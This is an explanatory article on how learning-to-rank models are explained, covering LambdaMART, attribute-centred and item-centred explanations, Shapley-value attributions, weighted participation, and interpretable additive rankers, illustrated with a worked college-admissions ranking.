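# Explaining learning-to-rank models: attribute-centred and item-centred explanations of ranking results

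## What does a ranking model produce, and which two kinds of explanation are on offer?

A learning-to-rank model, or ranker, is a machine-learning model that orders a set of items, such as web pages, products, films or job applicants. The ranker usually gives each item a numerical score, and a sorting step turns the scores into ranks, with rank 1 the best. Search engines, online shops and many recommender systems, which pick out items that a particular user may like, use rankers. Rankings also influence decisions in hiring, lending and university admissions, where a difference of one or two places can decide whether a candidate gets an interview.

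Researchers have developed two broad kinds of explanation for the resulting order. An attribute-centred explanation shows how the items' features, or attributes, contribute to the ranking. These are the measured properties that the ranker takes as input, such as a price or a test score. "Price matters more than reviews in this list of laptops" is an attribute-centred explanation. An item-centred explanation shows how particular items compare with others, or how their positions would change if their attribute values changed, as in "This laptop would overtake the one above it if it cost $50 less."

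### From features to an order

*Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval* (Liu, 2009) describes the standard pipeline, using web search as the example. For a query and a document, a program computes a list of numbers, the feature vector x. One number might be how often the query words occur in the document, another how heavily other pages link to it. A scoring function f maps each vector to a single number f(x), and sorting the documents by this score from high to low gives the ranking. Outside search there may be no query. For example, a model might rank the applicants for one course instead of the documents for one query.

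A learning algorithm trains the scoring function f on documents that human judges have graded for a set of queries, for example from "bad" to "perfect". It adjusts f until the function's output agrees with the grades as closely as possible. A loss function measures the disagreement, and Liu groups the algorithms partly by how much of the list this loss function uses at once.

Pointwise training takes one item at a time. Its loss, for example the squared difference between the item's grade and its score, doesn't depend on where the item ends up in the list. Pairwise training takes two items and penalises the model when the worse one scores higher. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* gives the general form as a sum of ℓ(f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)) over all pairs in which item i has the better grade. One common choice is ℓ(t) = log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which shrinks towards zero as the better item's score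 rises above the other's. Listwise training takes all the items for a query together, so its loss can depend on their positions.

The terms "pairwise" and "listwise" describe how a model is trained and can mislead readers about the finished model. As Liu points out, algorithms of both kinds usually still learn a function f that scores each item separately. Such a ranker computes an applicant's score without any information about the other applicants, and compares applicants only when it sorts the scores. An explanation method made for ordinary prediction models will therefore run on f without modification, but it will explain an applicant's score rather than their rank.

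LambdaMART is the best-known ranker over tabular features. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes it in full. It is typically trained to maximize NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), a measure of ranking quality. An item with grade l at position i adds (2ˡ − 1) / log(1 + i) to the total, so good items count for more near the top. Dividing the total by the highest total possible for that query gives a score between 0 and 1.

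NDCG is awkward to train on. Nudge a score slightly and the order stays the same, so NDCG stays the same too, until one score passes another and the measure jumps. It has no useful slope for a learning algorithm to follow. LambdaMART gets round this by first sorting the items by their current scores. For each pair in which item i deserves to stand above item j, it then computes a push of size

$$|\lambda_{ij}| = \frac{\sigma\,|\Delta \mathrm{NDCG}_{ij}|}{1+e^{\sigma(s_i-s_j)}}$$

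Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores, σ is a constant that sets the steepness, and ΔNDCG is the change in NDCG if the two items swapped places. The push is largest when the model has the pair in the wrong order and swapping them would change NDCG a lot. The algorithm adds up the pushes on each item, fits a small decision tree that predicts these totals from the features, adds the tree to the model and repeats the process. The final score is a weighted sum of the outputs of many trees, so the model has no single weight for each feature.

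LambdaMART is old for the field but still widely used. *EvoRank* (2026) notes that the standard boosted-tree packages XGBoost and LightGBM implement it. Newer models can beat it. In *Industry Insights from Comparing Deep Learning and GBDT Models*, Lutz, Wilm and Duwe (2025) compared the German retailer OTTO's production LambdaMART model with a simple neural network in an eight-week live test. The network brought more clicks and revenue but sold the same number of units. In *Metric-agnostic Learning-to-Rank via Boosting and Rank Approximation* (2026), SoftRankGBM, another boosted-tree method, outscored every LambdaMART implementation tested on two benchmark datasets.

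### Why a rank needs its own explanation

A small example from Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025), in *ShaRP*, a framework for explaining rankings over tables, makes the difference between score and rank concrete. Eight people apply to a college, which grades them on school marks (gpa), an admission test (sat) and an essay. It computes

score = 0.4 × gpa + 0.4 × sat + 0.2 × essay

and considers the top four for interview.

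| Rank | Applicant | gpa | sat | essay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | Cal | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 3 | Dia | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | Eli | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | Fay | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 6 | Kat | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 7 | Leo | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 8 | Osi | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

The college wrote this ranker's formula itself instead of training a model. Pliatsika and colleagues call such a ranker score-based, as opposed to learned. A reader can check every number by hand, and a learned f could replace the formula.

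Two pairs of applicants tie. Their order in the table matches the rule that the earlier row goes first when scores are equal. *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues, 2026) adopts this rule explicitly. Under this rule, Eli gets an interview and Fay does not, although their scores are identical, and their marks cannot explain the difference.

Suppose Dia's essay grade rises from 4 to 5. Her score goes from 4.4 to 4.6, tying her with Bob and Cal. Under the row rule, she stays third and no one below her moves. The better essay would contribute 0.2 points in an explanation of her score, but nothing in an explanation of her rank.

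If Fay makes the same improvement, from 3 to 4, her score also rises by 0.2, but this time she passes Eli, moves into fourth place and gets an interview. The effect of the same gain on a candidate's rank depends on the scores of the candidates just above.

A person's rank can also change when their own values stay the same. If Kat's essay mark rose from 2 to 5, she would score 4.6 and climb to third. Dia, Eli and Fay would each drop a place, and Eli would lose his interview even though his marks had not changed.

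Readers who can see the scoring formula may still misjudge what decides the order, because how much a feature matters to a ranking depends on both its weight and how its values vary among the competitors. The essay has the smallest weight here, yet Pliatsika and colleagues observe that ranking by the essay alone gives the same top four in the same order. In the table, gpa and sat add up to 9 for each of the first six applicants, so these two heavily weighted features contribute 3.6 points to all six, and only the essay separates them. The match is slightly lucky, since four applicants tie on an essay grade of 3 and the row rule happens to put Eli first among them.

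Standke and colleagues distinguish three perspectives on what it means for a ranking to change. A global measure compares two whole orders, as Kendall's tau distance does by counting the pairs of items that have switched. A top-k measure registers only changes in which items hold the first k places, and a local measure tracks a single item. If the ranking uses the essay alone instead of the college's formula, Kat falls behind Leo and Osi. Two of the 28 pairs have then switched, the top four has the same members, and Kat has dropped two places.

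### Starting from attributes or starting from items

The distinction between attribute-centred and item-centred explanation comes from visualization research. Al Hazwani, Schmid and colleagues (2022) drew it in *A Design Space for Explainable Ranking and Ranking Models* while reviewing work on explainable AI, recommender systems and data graphics. They describe attribute-centred tools as helping analysts understand how one or more chosen attributes contribute to the ranking. Their example is RankViz, which shows how attribute values are distributed within subsets of the items. Item-centred tools show the attributes of chosen items, for example in sensitivity analysis (changing inputs or weights and recording how the ranks change) or when comparing rankings.

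The distinction takes up only a couple of sentences in a two-page poster, which reports no test of it with users. The poster's main contribution is a design space of eight dimensions along which explanations of rankings can differ. The examples in the right-hand column apply these dimensions to the college.

| Dimension | Levels | With the eight applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Item count | one, several, all | Dia; Dia and Eli; all eight |
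| Attribute count | one, several, all | the essay; essay and sat; all three |
| Attribute type | categorical, numerical, mixed | numerical; mixed if the table also listed the school |
| Visual representation | text, item first, attribute first | a sentence about Dia; a row per person; a chart per feature |
| Attribute aggregation | single value, summary statistics, subset of values, full distribution | Dia's 4; the average essay, 3.5; the top four essays; all eight |
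| Explanation level | local, global | why Dia is third; how the formula orders any applicants |
| Model dependency | model-specific, model-agnostic | reading the weights; feeding in altered applicants and watching the output |
| Model interpretability | intrinsic, post hoc | the formula itself; a simpler model fitted to imitate it |

Usage varies for the terms in the last three rows. A local explanation is about a single decision and a global one is about how the whole model works, but Standke and colleagues use "global" more narrowly, for the effect on one entire list. An intrinsic explanation comes directly from a model that people can read, while a post hoc explanation comes from outside the model, after training. Al Hazwani and colleagues define "post hoc" by a helper model that mimics the original, but many methods called post hoc only query the ranker and never build a second model.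 Zhang and Chen (2018), in *Explainable Recommendation*, also merge the last two rows by using "model-agnostic" and "post hoc" for the same approach.

Al Hazwani and colleagues placed four existing methods in their space. They classified three as local, model-agnostic and post hoc, and the fourth, a ranker built as a sum of separate per-feature functions, as global and intrinsic. The model-agnostic label looks doubtful for one method, which is based on Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM uses gradients inside a neural network. They also found few methods for most combinations of levels, and sketched what end users, data analysts and model developers might each need.

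Visual representation, which has item-first and attribute-first levels, is the dimension closest to the distinction between item-centred and attribute-centred explanations. Al Hazwani and colleagues cite one tool, LineUp, as an example of both levels.

*LineUp* (Gratzl, Lex and colleagues, 2013) supports both attribute-centred and item-centred explanations. It draws each item as a horizontal bar with one coloured segment per attribute, whose length is that attribute's weighted share of the score. Dia's bar would have segments of 2.0 for gpa, 1.6 for sat and 0.8 for the essay. An analyst who looks down the essay column, or drags its header wider to raise its weight and re-rank the list, is starting from an attribute. The same analyst could instead start from two items and compare Eli's and Fay's bars side by side. Eli's gpa and sat segments are 1.6 and 2.0, Fay's are 2.0 and 1.6, and their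 essay segments are equal, which shows how two different applicants both reach 4.2.

LineUp can also keep a snapshot of the old order next to the new one, with a line joining each item's two positions. A steep line marks a large move. The 2013 version did not compute how much an attribute must change for an item to reach a given rank, so users had to try out changes by hand. Gratzl and colleagues left that computation to future work.

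The other item-centred example, *Auditing the Sensitivity of Graph-based Ranking with Visual Analytics* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2020), studies algorithms such as PageRank, which rank the nodes of a network by their links. Its tool removes one node, runs the ranking again and measures how far the remaining nodes have moved. In a network of political blogs, removing a single liberal blog cut the liberal share of the top 100 from 82% to 77%. Removing a node can change the remaining scores because each score depends on other nodes. In the college table, each score depends only on one applicant's marks, so removing Dia would leave the other scores unchanged and move everyone below her up one place.

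The distinction concerns where an explanation starts, and it does not divide software into two groups. Some explanations combine features of both kinds. For example, a list of how much gpa, sat and essay each contributed to Dia's third place concerns one chosen item, but it reports the result feature by feature.

Standke and colleagues classify explanations differently. Value-based explanations describe the values in an item's record, such as Dia's essay grade of 4, while function-based explanations describe parts of the ranking function, such as the weight of 0.2 that the college puts on essays. Either kind can help someone who starts from an attribute or from an item.

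### Masking and the Shapley value

Many explanations are feature attributions, which give each feature a number measuring how much it contributed to a stated outcome. The college's formula cannot score an applicant who has no essay grade, so we can't measure the essay's contribution by removing the grade and seeing what changes. The usual solution is masking, which replaces the hidden value with values from other data and averages the results. The average essay grade in the table is 3.5, so Dia's average score with her essay masked is 3.6 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 4.3. Her real score is 4.4, so the essay seems to contribute 0.1.

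Pliatsika and colleagues describe three ways to choose the replacement values. The first takes the replacements for all hidden values from the same real row. The second draws each replacement separately, which can produce combinations that nobody in the data has, such as a gpa of 3 with a sat of 5. The third takes every replacement from one fixed item, the baseline. The choice can change the answer because it changes what the item is compared with.

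A second difficulty is that the effect of hiding one feature may depend on which others are already hidden. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging over all the possibilities. In that theory it divides a group's winnings among the players. Here the players are the features:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\bigl(\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\bigr)$$

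P is the set of all features, and S is any subset that leaves out feature i. The value ν(S) is the expected outcome when the features in S keep their real values and the rest are masked, minus the expected outcome when all features are masked. The bracket on the right is the change in ν from revealing feature i when the features in S are already revealed. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of revealing the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value of a feature is therefore the average change in ν when that feature is revealed, if the features are revealed one at a time in random order.

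With three features, the essay can appear first (weight 1/3), after gpa alone or after sat alone (1/6 each), or last (1/3). For Dia's score the change is 0.1 in every case, because the college's formula only adds things up. Drawing replacements from all eight rows, her Shapley values are:

- gpa: 0.4 × (5 − 4.25) = +0.3
- sat: 0.4 × (4 − 4.25) = −0.1
- essay: 0.2 × (4 − 3.5) = +0.1

Dia's three values sum to 0.3, the gap between her score of 4.4 and the average score of 4.1. This illustrates the efficiency property, by which the contributions of all the features add up to the difference between an item's actual outcome and the average outcome. Anyone who receives an explanation can use this property to check the arithmetic. An explanation that passes the check can still be a poor one, because it may account for the wrong outcome. Dia's values explain her score but not why she is third, so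 Pliatsika and colleagues use the rank itself in place of ν.

For a sum of trees, or for a rank, the changes differ from one subset to the next, so averaging them takes more computation. The number of subsets grows from 8 with three features to about a billion with thirty. Standke and colleagues proved that some exact calculations of this type for rankings are feasible with many features while others are intractable, and that random sampling gives a good approximation in every case they considered.

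### A second meaning of "item-based"

Research on recommender systems has long used a phrase that sounds like "item-centred" and means something else. *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback*, a *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021)

 study of recommendations learned from users' behaviour, gives the standard wording: an item-based explanation takes the form "the item was recommended because you liked similar items", and a user-based one points to similar users who liked it.

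Item-centred explanation goes back to early recommender systems. Zhang and Chen trace it to work from 1999 and to item-based collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's rating of an item from ratings of similar items. Because the prediction is based on those similar items, they can also be used to explain it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI*, give the examples of Netflix, which points to films that resemble ones the user rated highly, and Amazon, which ties new suggestions to past purchases. They distinguish these from feature-based explanations, which highlight properties of the recommended item that the user is likely to care about.

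An item-centred explanation of a ranking refers to competing items in the same list, whereas a "because you liked" explanation refers to items from the user's history. If a viewer is told that a thriller was recommended because she enjoyed two others, she still does not know why it ranks above the comedy in second place, or what would have put the comedy first.

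## Which attributes drive the ranker as a whole?

The college's weights are a poor guide to which attributes drive its ranking, although weights are usually what people look at first. The essay has the smallest weight, yet Pliatsika and colleagues observed that ranking by the essay alone reproduces the top four. A global explanation therefore has to measure how much each attribute influences the order. Researchers have proposed several such measures, and they do not always agree.

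### Why weight and influence come apart

Besides its weight and the spread of its values, a feature's influence depends on how those values line up with the other features. For a weighted sum, a standard piece of statistics splits the spread of the scores among the features:

$$\text{share}_j=\frac{w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_j,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

Var(f) is the variance of the scores. The covariance Cov(xⱼ, f) is large when items with high values of feature j tend to have high scores. If every applicant had the same gpa, the covariance would be zero, and so would gpa's share, whatever its weight. The shares add up to 1.

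Over the eight applicants, the shares are 29% for gpa, 46% for sat and 25% for the essay. Gpa and sat have the same weight and the same set of grades (three 5s, four 4s and a 3), but their shares differ because different applicants have the 5s. Bob and Cal, who wrote the best essays, have their 5s in sat, while Kat, who wrote the worst, has a 5 in gpa. A good sat mark therefore tends to add to an existing lead, while a good gpa mark partly makes up for a weak essay.

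This can matter legally. New York State does not allow schools to use state test scores as the "sole, primary or major factor" in admissions, and schools and districts have read the rule as capping test scores at 50% of the total points. Gale and Marian point out in *Explaining Monotonic Ranking Functions* that a school can keep to the cap while the scores still determine who gets in, possibly without anyone at the school noticing.

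### Recipe and Ingredients

*A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018) presents Ranking Facts, a web tool that produces a label for a ranking, modelled on food labels. The label distinguishes an attribute's weight from its influence, and two of its six panels cover what drives the order.

The Recipe panel shows the designer's stated intentions. For a linear formula f(x) = Σ wⱼxⱼ, it lists each attribute with its weight wⱼ. The Ingredients panel lists the attributes most strongly associated with a high rank, in order of importance. Yang and colleagues leave the method for finding them open. One option is to fit a linear model to the outcome,

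$$\hat{y}=\beta_0+\sum_{j\in A}\beta_j x_j,$$

where A can include attributes that the scoring formula never uses, and to list the attributes with the largest fitted coefficients βⱼ. (The coefficients are comparable only if the attributes are on a common scale.) An attribute can therefore appear among the Ingredients because it goes along with high rank, although the ranker ignores it. That is useful to someone who wants to know what kind of item ends up on top, and misleading to someone who wants to know how the ranker works.

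Each panel opens into a detailed view with the minimum, maximum and median of every listed attribute, for the top ten items and for all items. Yang and colleagues demonstrate it on a ranking of computer science departments. The scoring formula includes the average score on the GRE, a graduate school admission test, but GRE is missing from the Ingredients because it hardly separates the best departments from the rest. In the detailed view, its range and median are very similar in the top ten and overall. The subset displays in RankViz allow the same comparison.

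In the college table, the median gpa is 4 both among the top four and among all eight applicants. The median sat rises from 4 overall to 5 in the top four, and the median essay from 3 to 4.5. By this comparison, the essay separates the interviewees from the rest most clearly, although it has the smallest weight.

### Participation in the top k

Comparing medians gives no single number for an attribute's part in the selection. Gale and Marian wanted one that school administrators could set beside the weights. Suppose that a ranker selects the top k items and that Tₖ is the lowest score among them. With all attributes on one scale and weights that add up to 1, an imaginary item with the value Tₖ on every attribute would sit exactly on the threshold. For each selected item o, let S(o) be the attributes on which o does at least as well as this imaginary item. Each selected item then has one unit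 of credit, which the formula divides among the attributes in S(o) in proportion to their weights W:

$$WA_k(p)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\substack{o\,\in\,\text{top }k\\ p\,\in\,S(o)}}\frac{W_p}{\sum_{q\in S(o)}W_q}$$

The result is the weighted participation of attribute p. (Gale and Marian's printed definition divides by the number of all items, but their worked figures divide by k, as here.)

In the main example, a ranker picks the best 50 of 1,000 items by 0.5X + 0.5Y. Y is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and X clusters around 0.5. The threshold is 0.76. Of the 50 selected items, 11 exceed it on both attributes, 36 only on Y and 3 only on X. Y's participation is (11/2 + 36)/50 = 0.83 and X's is 0.17, although the two attributes have equal weights.

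In the earlier paper *Metrics for Explainable Ranking Functions*, Gale and Marian (2019) used a simpler measure of an attribute's importance, the share of selected items that reach the threshold on that attribute. They looked for weights that would make X and Y equally important by this measure, and found 0.78 for X and 0.22 for Y. A designer who wants two attributes to count equally may have to give one more than three times the weight of the other.

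Dividing the credit by weight keeps a low-weight attribute from getting much credit for values that clear the threshold by chance. Gale and Marian add a third attribute, Z, with a weight of 0.02 and evenly spread values. About a quarter of all items clear the threshold on Z by chance. If each item split its credit equally, Z would get a participation of 0.12, close to X's 0.15. With the weights in the formula, Z's participation is 0.01.

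A related weakness remains because participation rewards high values among the winners regardless of whether the losers have them too. In another of Gale and Marian's examples, X again clusters around 0.5, but Y now clusters tightly around 0.75. X varies three times as much as Y, so it accounts for 90% of the variance of the scores. X also scores higher on their own measure of "disqualifying power", the share of items whose value on one attribute rules them out even with perfect values elsewhere. About half the items fail on X alone and almost none on Y. Yet participation is 0.42 for X and 0.58 for Y, because roughly half of all items reach the threshold of about 0.75 on Y, whether or not the ranker selects them.

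The college table shows how far the measures can diverge, with k = 4 and a threshold of 4.2:

| Measure | gpa | sat | essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Share of score variance | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Median in the top four (all eight) | 4 (4) | 5 (4) | 4.5 (3) |
| Weighted participation | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

The essay has the lowest participation but the largest rise in its median, so even with three attributes and eight people, which attribute matters most depends on the measure. Anyone who publishes an importance score should say what it measures.

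Gale and Marian also applied weighted participation to the grades and test scores of about 80,000 New York City seventh-graders in each of two years. One high school gave grades a weight of 55% and state tests 45%, but the participation of grades was 71% to 75%, depending on how many students the researchers selected and from which area. The maths and English tests had equal weights, but maths had a participation of 15% to 20% and English only 9% to 11%. Some of the excess for grades could come from the weakness above, if grades run high among these students. The difference between the two tests is still surprising for a school that meant to treat them alike. Administrators told Gale and Marian that they often chose weights without knowing how the marks were distributed, and one said, "I just give the same weight to Math and ELA" (English language arts).

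### How much did the choice of a weight matter?

A designer may also ask what difference it made to pick this weight and not another. Standke and colleagues answer with a Shapley value in which the players are the weights. For a set C of weights, they keep the weights in C at their actual values w and draw the others at random from a stated distribution:

$$\nu(C)=-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e(r(M\circ u))\;\big|\;u_j=w_j\ \text{for all } j\in C\bigr]$$

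M is the table of items, u is a set of weights, M∘u is the table with each column multiplied by its weight, and r sorts the rows by their totals. The effect function e measures how far the new order is from the actual one, for example by Kendall's tau distance, which counts the pairs of items whose relative order has changed. Because of the minus sign, a weight scores higher when it preserves the actual order.

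Their worked example has four items with two attributes each: (20, 26), (30, 13), (40, 0) and (0, 39). With both weights set to 1, the totals are 46, 43, 40 and 39, so the items rank in the order given. Each weight could equally well have been 2. Doubling both weights leaves the ranking unchanged. Doubling only the second moves the last item to first place, and doubling only the first reverses the order of the top three. Each of these two changes swaps the relative order of three pairs of items.

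With both weights random, the expected number of switches is 1.5. Fixing one weight at 1 leaves it at 1.5, and fixing both brings it to 0. The two weights share the improvement equally, with 0.75 each, because only their ratio affects the order and neither weight alone determines that ratio.

Two weights that matter equally to the list as a whole can matter very differently to one item in it. If the effect is the position of the fourth item, the weights score +3/8 and −9/8, measured in places gained. These add up to −0.75 because the item ranks fourth, while random weights would put it at 3.25 on average. The second weight has the lower score because the item's only good result requires that weight to be 2.

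Most of the paper concerns which of these scores a computer can calculate exactly when there are many attributes. For Kendall's tau, Standke and colleagues calculate the expected number of switches by adding up each pair's probability of switching. For a weighted sum of moderate whole numbers, an algorithm can find each probability efficiently by going through the attributes one at a time and tracking the possible score differences. The same approach works for one item's position, but it fails for the largest move made by any item and for membership of the top k, because these depend on many items at once. Standke and colleagues prove that calculating these two scores exactly is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, a task for which nobody knows an efficient method. With a fixed number of attributes, all the scores can be calculated efficiently, and most practical scoring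 formulas have few attributes.

Standke and colleagues extend the results to the importance of whole columns, where the calculation drops a column instead of changing its weight. In the college table, the rows are already in rank order, so a formula with no columns leaves every applicant tied and the row rule returns the actual ranking. The columns' values must then add up to zero, a problem that shuffling the rows first would avoid. Standke and colleagues worked out the mathematics but ran no tests on real rankings, and they leave open whether the scores match people's intuitions about what drives a ranking. The result also depends on the distribution of alternative weights, which the analyst has to choose.

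### When only the ranking is public

All these measures require the scoring formula, or at least the set of attributes in it. Publishers of university rankings and similar lists often don't disclose the details. Outsiders can then train their own ranker to reproduce the published order and explain that ranker instead.

Yuan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *TRIVEA*, do this in an interactive system. They trained six kinds of ranker, including LambdaMART, on two collections: the Times Higher Education rankings of 818 universities from 2011 to 2016, with 10 attributes, and rankings of the finances of the 50 US states from 2006 to 2016, with 33 attributes. The best model for universities, which learns from pairs of items, fit the published rankings with an NDCG of 0.65 over the top ten, while two others scored only about 0.2. The best score for state finances was 0.63. An explanation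 of a fitted ranker applies to the published ranking only as far as the two agree.

TRIVEA measures attribute influence with LIME, a method first made for classifiers. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an item, runs them through the ranker and fits a linear regression to the resulting scores. Each regression coefficient serves as an attribute's contribution to the score near that item. Yuan and colleagues use scores instead of ranks because ranks are bounded, so an item in first place cannot rise however much its values improve. They also offer an alternative measure based on individual conditional expectation (ICE), which tracks how an item's score changes as one attribute varies.

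The screen shows three kinds of chart for any range of ranks that the user selects:

- The deviation plot has a row for each published rank and a dot for each fitted ranker. The further a dot lies from the left edge, the further that ranker misplaced the item.
- The importance distribution plots have a strip for each attribute, with a dot for each item at its contribution. The strips run from the highest average contribution in the selected range to the lowest. Colour shows an item's rank, and items that the ranker misplaced badly get smaller dots.
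- The correlation plots set an attribute's contribution against its value, so a user can see whether, for example, universities with more international students also get more influence from that attribute.

Users can compare rankers, years or two ranges of ranks. TRIVEA rescales all contributions to run from 0 to 1 because negative values made the charts harder to read. However, LIME ignores dependence between attributes and can give a negative coefficient to an attribute that should help an item rank higher. After rescaling, users can no longer see the negative sign that would help them notice this problem.

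Yuan and colleagues wrote two scenarios to show the system in use. In one, a student compares universities ranked 1 to 50 with those ranked 51 to 100. When the student switches from LIME to the ICE measure, the student–staff ratio becomes the top influence, contradicting LIME. In the other, an official studies New Jersey's fall from 34th to 46th place between 2006 and 2008, partly with a LambdaMART model whose NDCG on the state data was 0.38. The official concludes that a higher ratio of tax to income and lower current assets hurt the state's rank. The charts support only the weaker claim that these attributes changed as the rank fell and that a fitted model associates them with rank.

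The evaluation of TRIVEA consisted of feedback from four researchers, who watched a training video, explored the data freely and answered questions in writing and in conversation. All four felt comfortable with the system, and they liked being able to filter out items that the rankers had misplaced. Yuan and colleagues designed TRIVEA for people without training in data science, but all four had doctorates in computer science or engineering. There was no control group and no task with a right answer, so the feedback gives little evidence that TRIVEA helps its intended users understand a ranking.

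A published order may also depend on something that the published attributes leave out. Yan, Shetiya and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses*, consider a university that adds points for applicants from disadvantaged groups and publishes neither the groups nor the points. They assume the score

$$f_w(t)=\text{bonus}(t)+\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j\,t[j]$$

where t[j] is applicant t's value on attribute j, and look for weights and bonuses that reproduce the ranking exactly. In one version of the problem, at most k applicants may each receive a bonus of any size. In another, there are g groups with at most k members in total, and everyone in a group gets the same bonus. Without such limits the task would be trivial, since a separate bonus for each applicant can produce any order.

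Their example has eight applicants, each with an entrance test score and an SAT score. The applicant ranked seventh has scores of 6.9 and 4.2, while the applicant ranked fourth has 6.0 and 3.2. No formula with positive weights on these two scores alone can produce this order, so the fourth-place applicant must have had a bonus. The formula is 2 × test + SAT, plus 5 for applicants in the disadvantaged group.

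A bonus of 5.1 would give the same order, so an auditor could not work out the exact formula from the ranking. The applicant in last place also belongs to the group but would come last even without the bonus, so the auditor could not tell from the order that this applicant had received it.

Yan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They give an exact method for a small, fixed number of attributes. Each pair of applicants divides the possible weights into those that favour one and those that favour the other. Together, these divisions split the space of weights into regions, and all the weights in a region produce the same order. The algorithm compares each region's order with the published one and finds the largest set of applicants who appear in the same sequence in both, which leaves everyone else needing a bonus. Within a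 limit of 30 minutes, this method could handle only about 5,000 applicants and two attributes.

Their practical method expresses the problem as a set of linear inequalities, with yes-or-no variables for group membership, and solves it with standard optimization software. They tested it on the 2009 results of India's Joint Entrance Examination, which included maths, physics and chemistry marks for 384,970 candidates. They added 4 points to the scores of female candidates, ranked everyone, and gave the software only the marks and the ranking. It handled 300,000 candidates within the time limit and exactly recovered both the added points and who had received them. When they also added 6 points for candidates from underprivileged categories, it handled up to 275,000.

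The test shows that the method finds a linear formula with group bonuses when such a formula produced the ranking. Yan and colleagues added the bonuses themselves, so the test does not show what happens with a real university's ranking. They suggest that a failure to find a solution would be evidence that members of a group had received unequal bonuses. Such a failure could equally mean that the university's formula was not linear.

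### Rankers built to be readable

A developer who controls the ranker can avoid this detective work by training a model whose parts people can inspect. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, do so with a score that is a sum of curves, one for each feature:

$$\hat{y}=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

A generalized additive model computes a score by adding up one curve per feature, and the training data determine the shape of each curve. A curve for distance might fall steeply over the first kilometre and then flatten out. The college's formula is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Each curve depends on only one feature, so plotting them all shows the complete model. This also makes such rankers useful for testing other explanation methods. Zhuang and colleagues use a small neural network for each curve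 and train the networks together with a ranking loss.

Rankers also use information about the query or the user, such as the time of day or the type of device. Adding a curve for the time of day would achieve nothing, because it would raise every score in the list by the same amount and leave the order alone. Zhuang and colleagues let such context features q set the importance of the item features instead:

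$$\hat{y}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j(q)\,f_j(x_j)$$

Distance might get a larger weight in a search for a hotel than in one for a convention centre. Each weight wⱼ(q) is itself a sum of one-feature functions, so people can inspect the effect of context in the same way. For any one query, the score is still a plain sum of curves.

An additive model cannot learn that distance matters less for a cheap hotel than for an expensive one, because that would take a function of two features. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out such interactions may reduce accuracy. On three datasets, their models ranked significantly better than earlier additive models, and they could replace the neural networks with simple curves made of straight segments with little further loss of accuracy. These comparisons are among readable models, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by switching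 from LambdaMART.

An attribute's weight can also differ from its influence in an additive model with readable curves, so readers need to see where the items lie along those curves. Another New York high school in Gale and Marian's study used a points table, which is in effect a hand-made additive model with stepped curves. It gave 35 points for grades, 35 for state tests and 30 for attendance and punctuality. Any test score above 4 earned full marks, and 45% of the students in the school's district scored above 4. The test curve was flat for all of them, so the tests could screen out weaker applicants but could not distinguish between strong ones. The school had about 100 places and 1,800 applicants. It admitted only students with the full 100 points, and had to choose among them by lottery.

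### The top of a ranking and the middle

A global explanation also has to average over items in very different positions. Gale and Marian looked at 1,537 results from decathlon competitions, where the final score is the sum of the points from ten events. The 110 metres hurdles had the largest participation at every cut-off, because performances in it vary most. Among the best athletes, the other fast running events and the long jump also dominated, while the shot put and the 1,500 metres counted for little. In their simulations with four equally weighted attributes, the participations moved towards 0.25 each as the selection grew to include everyone. By then the threshold is the lowest score in the data, and the measure no longer distinguishes between the attributes.

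TRIVEA's university scenario has a similar pattern. Among the universities ranked 51 to 100, teaching and the percentage of female students each had more influence when their values were higher. The percentage of female students showed no such relationship in the top 50, a difference that a single figure for all 100 universities would have hidden.

In the college table, sat has the largest share of the score variance and the essay the smallest. But Osi alone accounts for 63% of that variance. He is last by a wide margin, mainly because of his low gpa and sat marks. Among the first six applicants, the essay alone determines the order. Kat's essay lowers her score by 0.3 points compared with the average applicant, which cancels everything she gains from her top gpa mark. She would not learn this from the global shares, which show the essay as the least important attribute.

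## Which attributes shaped one result list?

A listwise feature attribution gives each feature one number for its contribution to the order of a single list, such as the results of one search or the eight college applicants. A global measure instead describes a ranker across many lists or items.

### Why averaging over the items fails

SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values, explains one number at a time, which for a ranker is normally a single item's score. The obvious shortcut for explaining a whole list is to run SHAP on every item and average the results. EXS, an early explanation method for search, takes a similar shortcut with LIME. According to *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2025), EXS explains separately why each of the first k documents stays in the top k, then adds up the attributions.

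The shortcut fails because a feature can raise every score without affecting the order. Suppose the college gives 2 extra points for a complete application. All eight applicants have one, but only half the people in a wider pool do. If the replacement values come from that pool, hiding this feature lowers each applicant's score by 1 point on average. The average attribution is therefore +1.0, more than three times the largest of the values behind Dia's score. But if the college dropped the rule, all eight applicants would lose 2 points and their order would stay the same.

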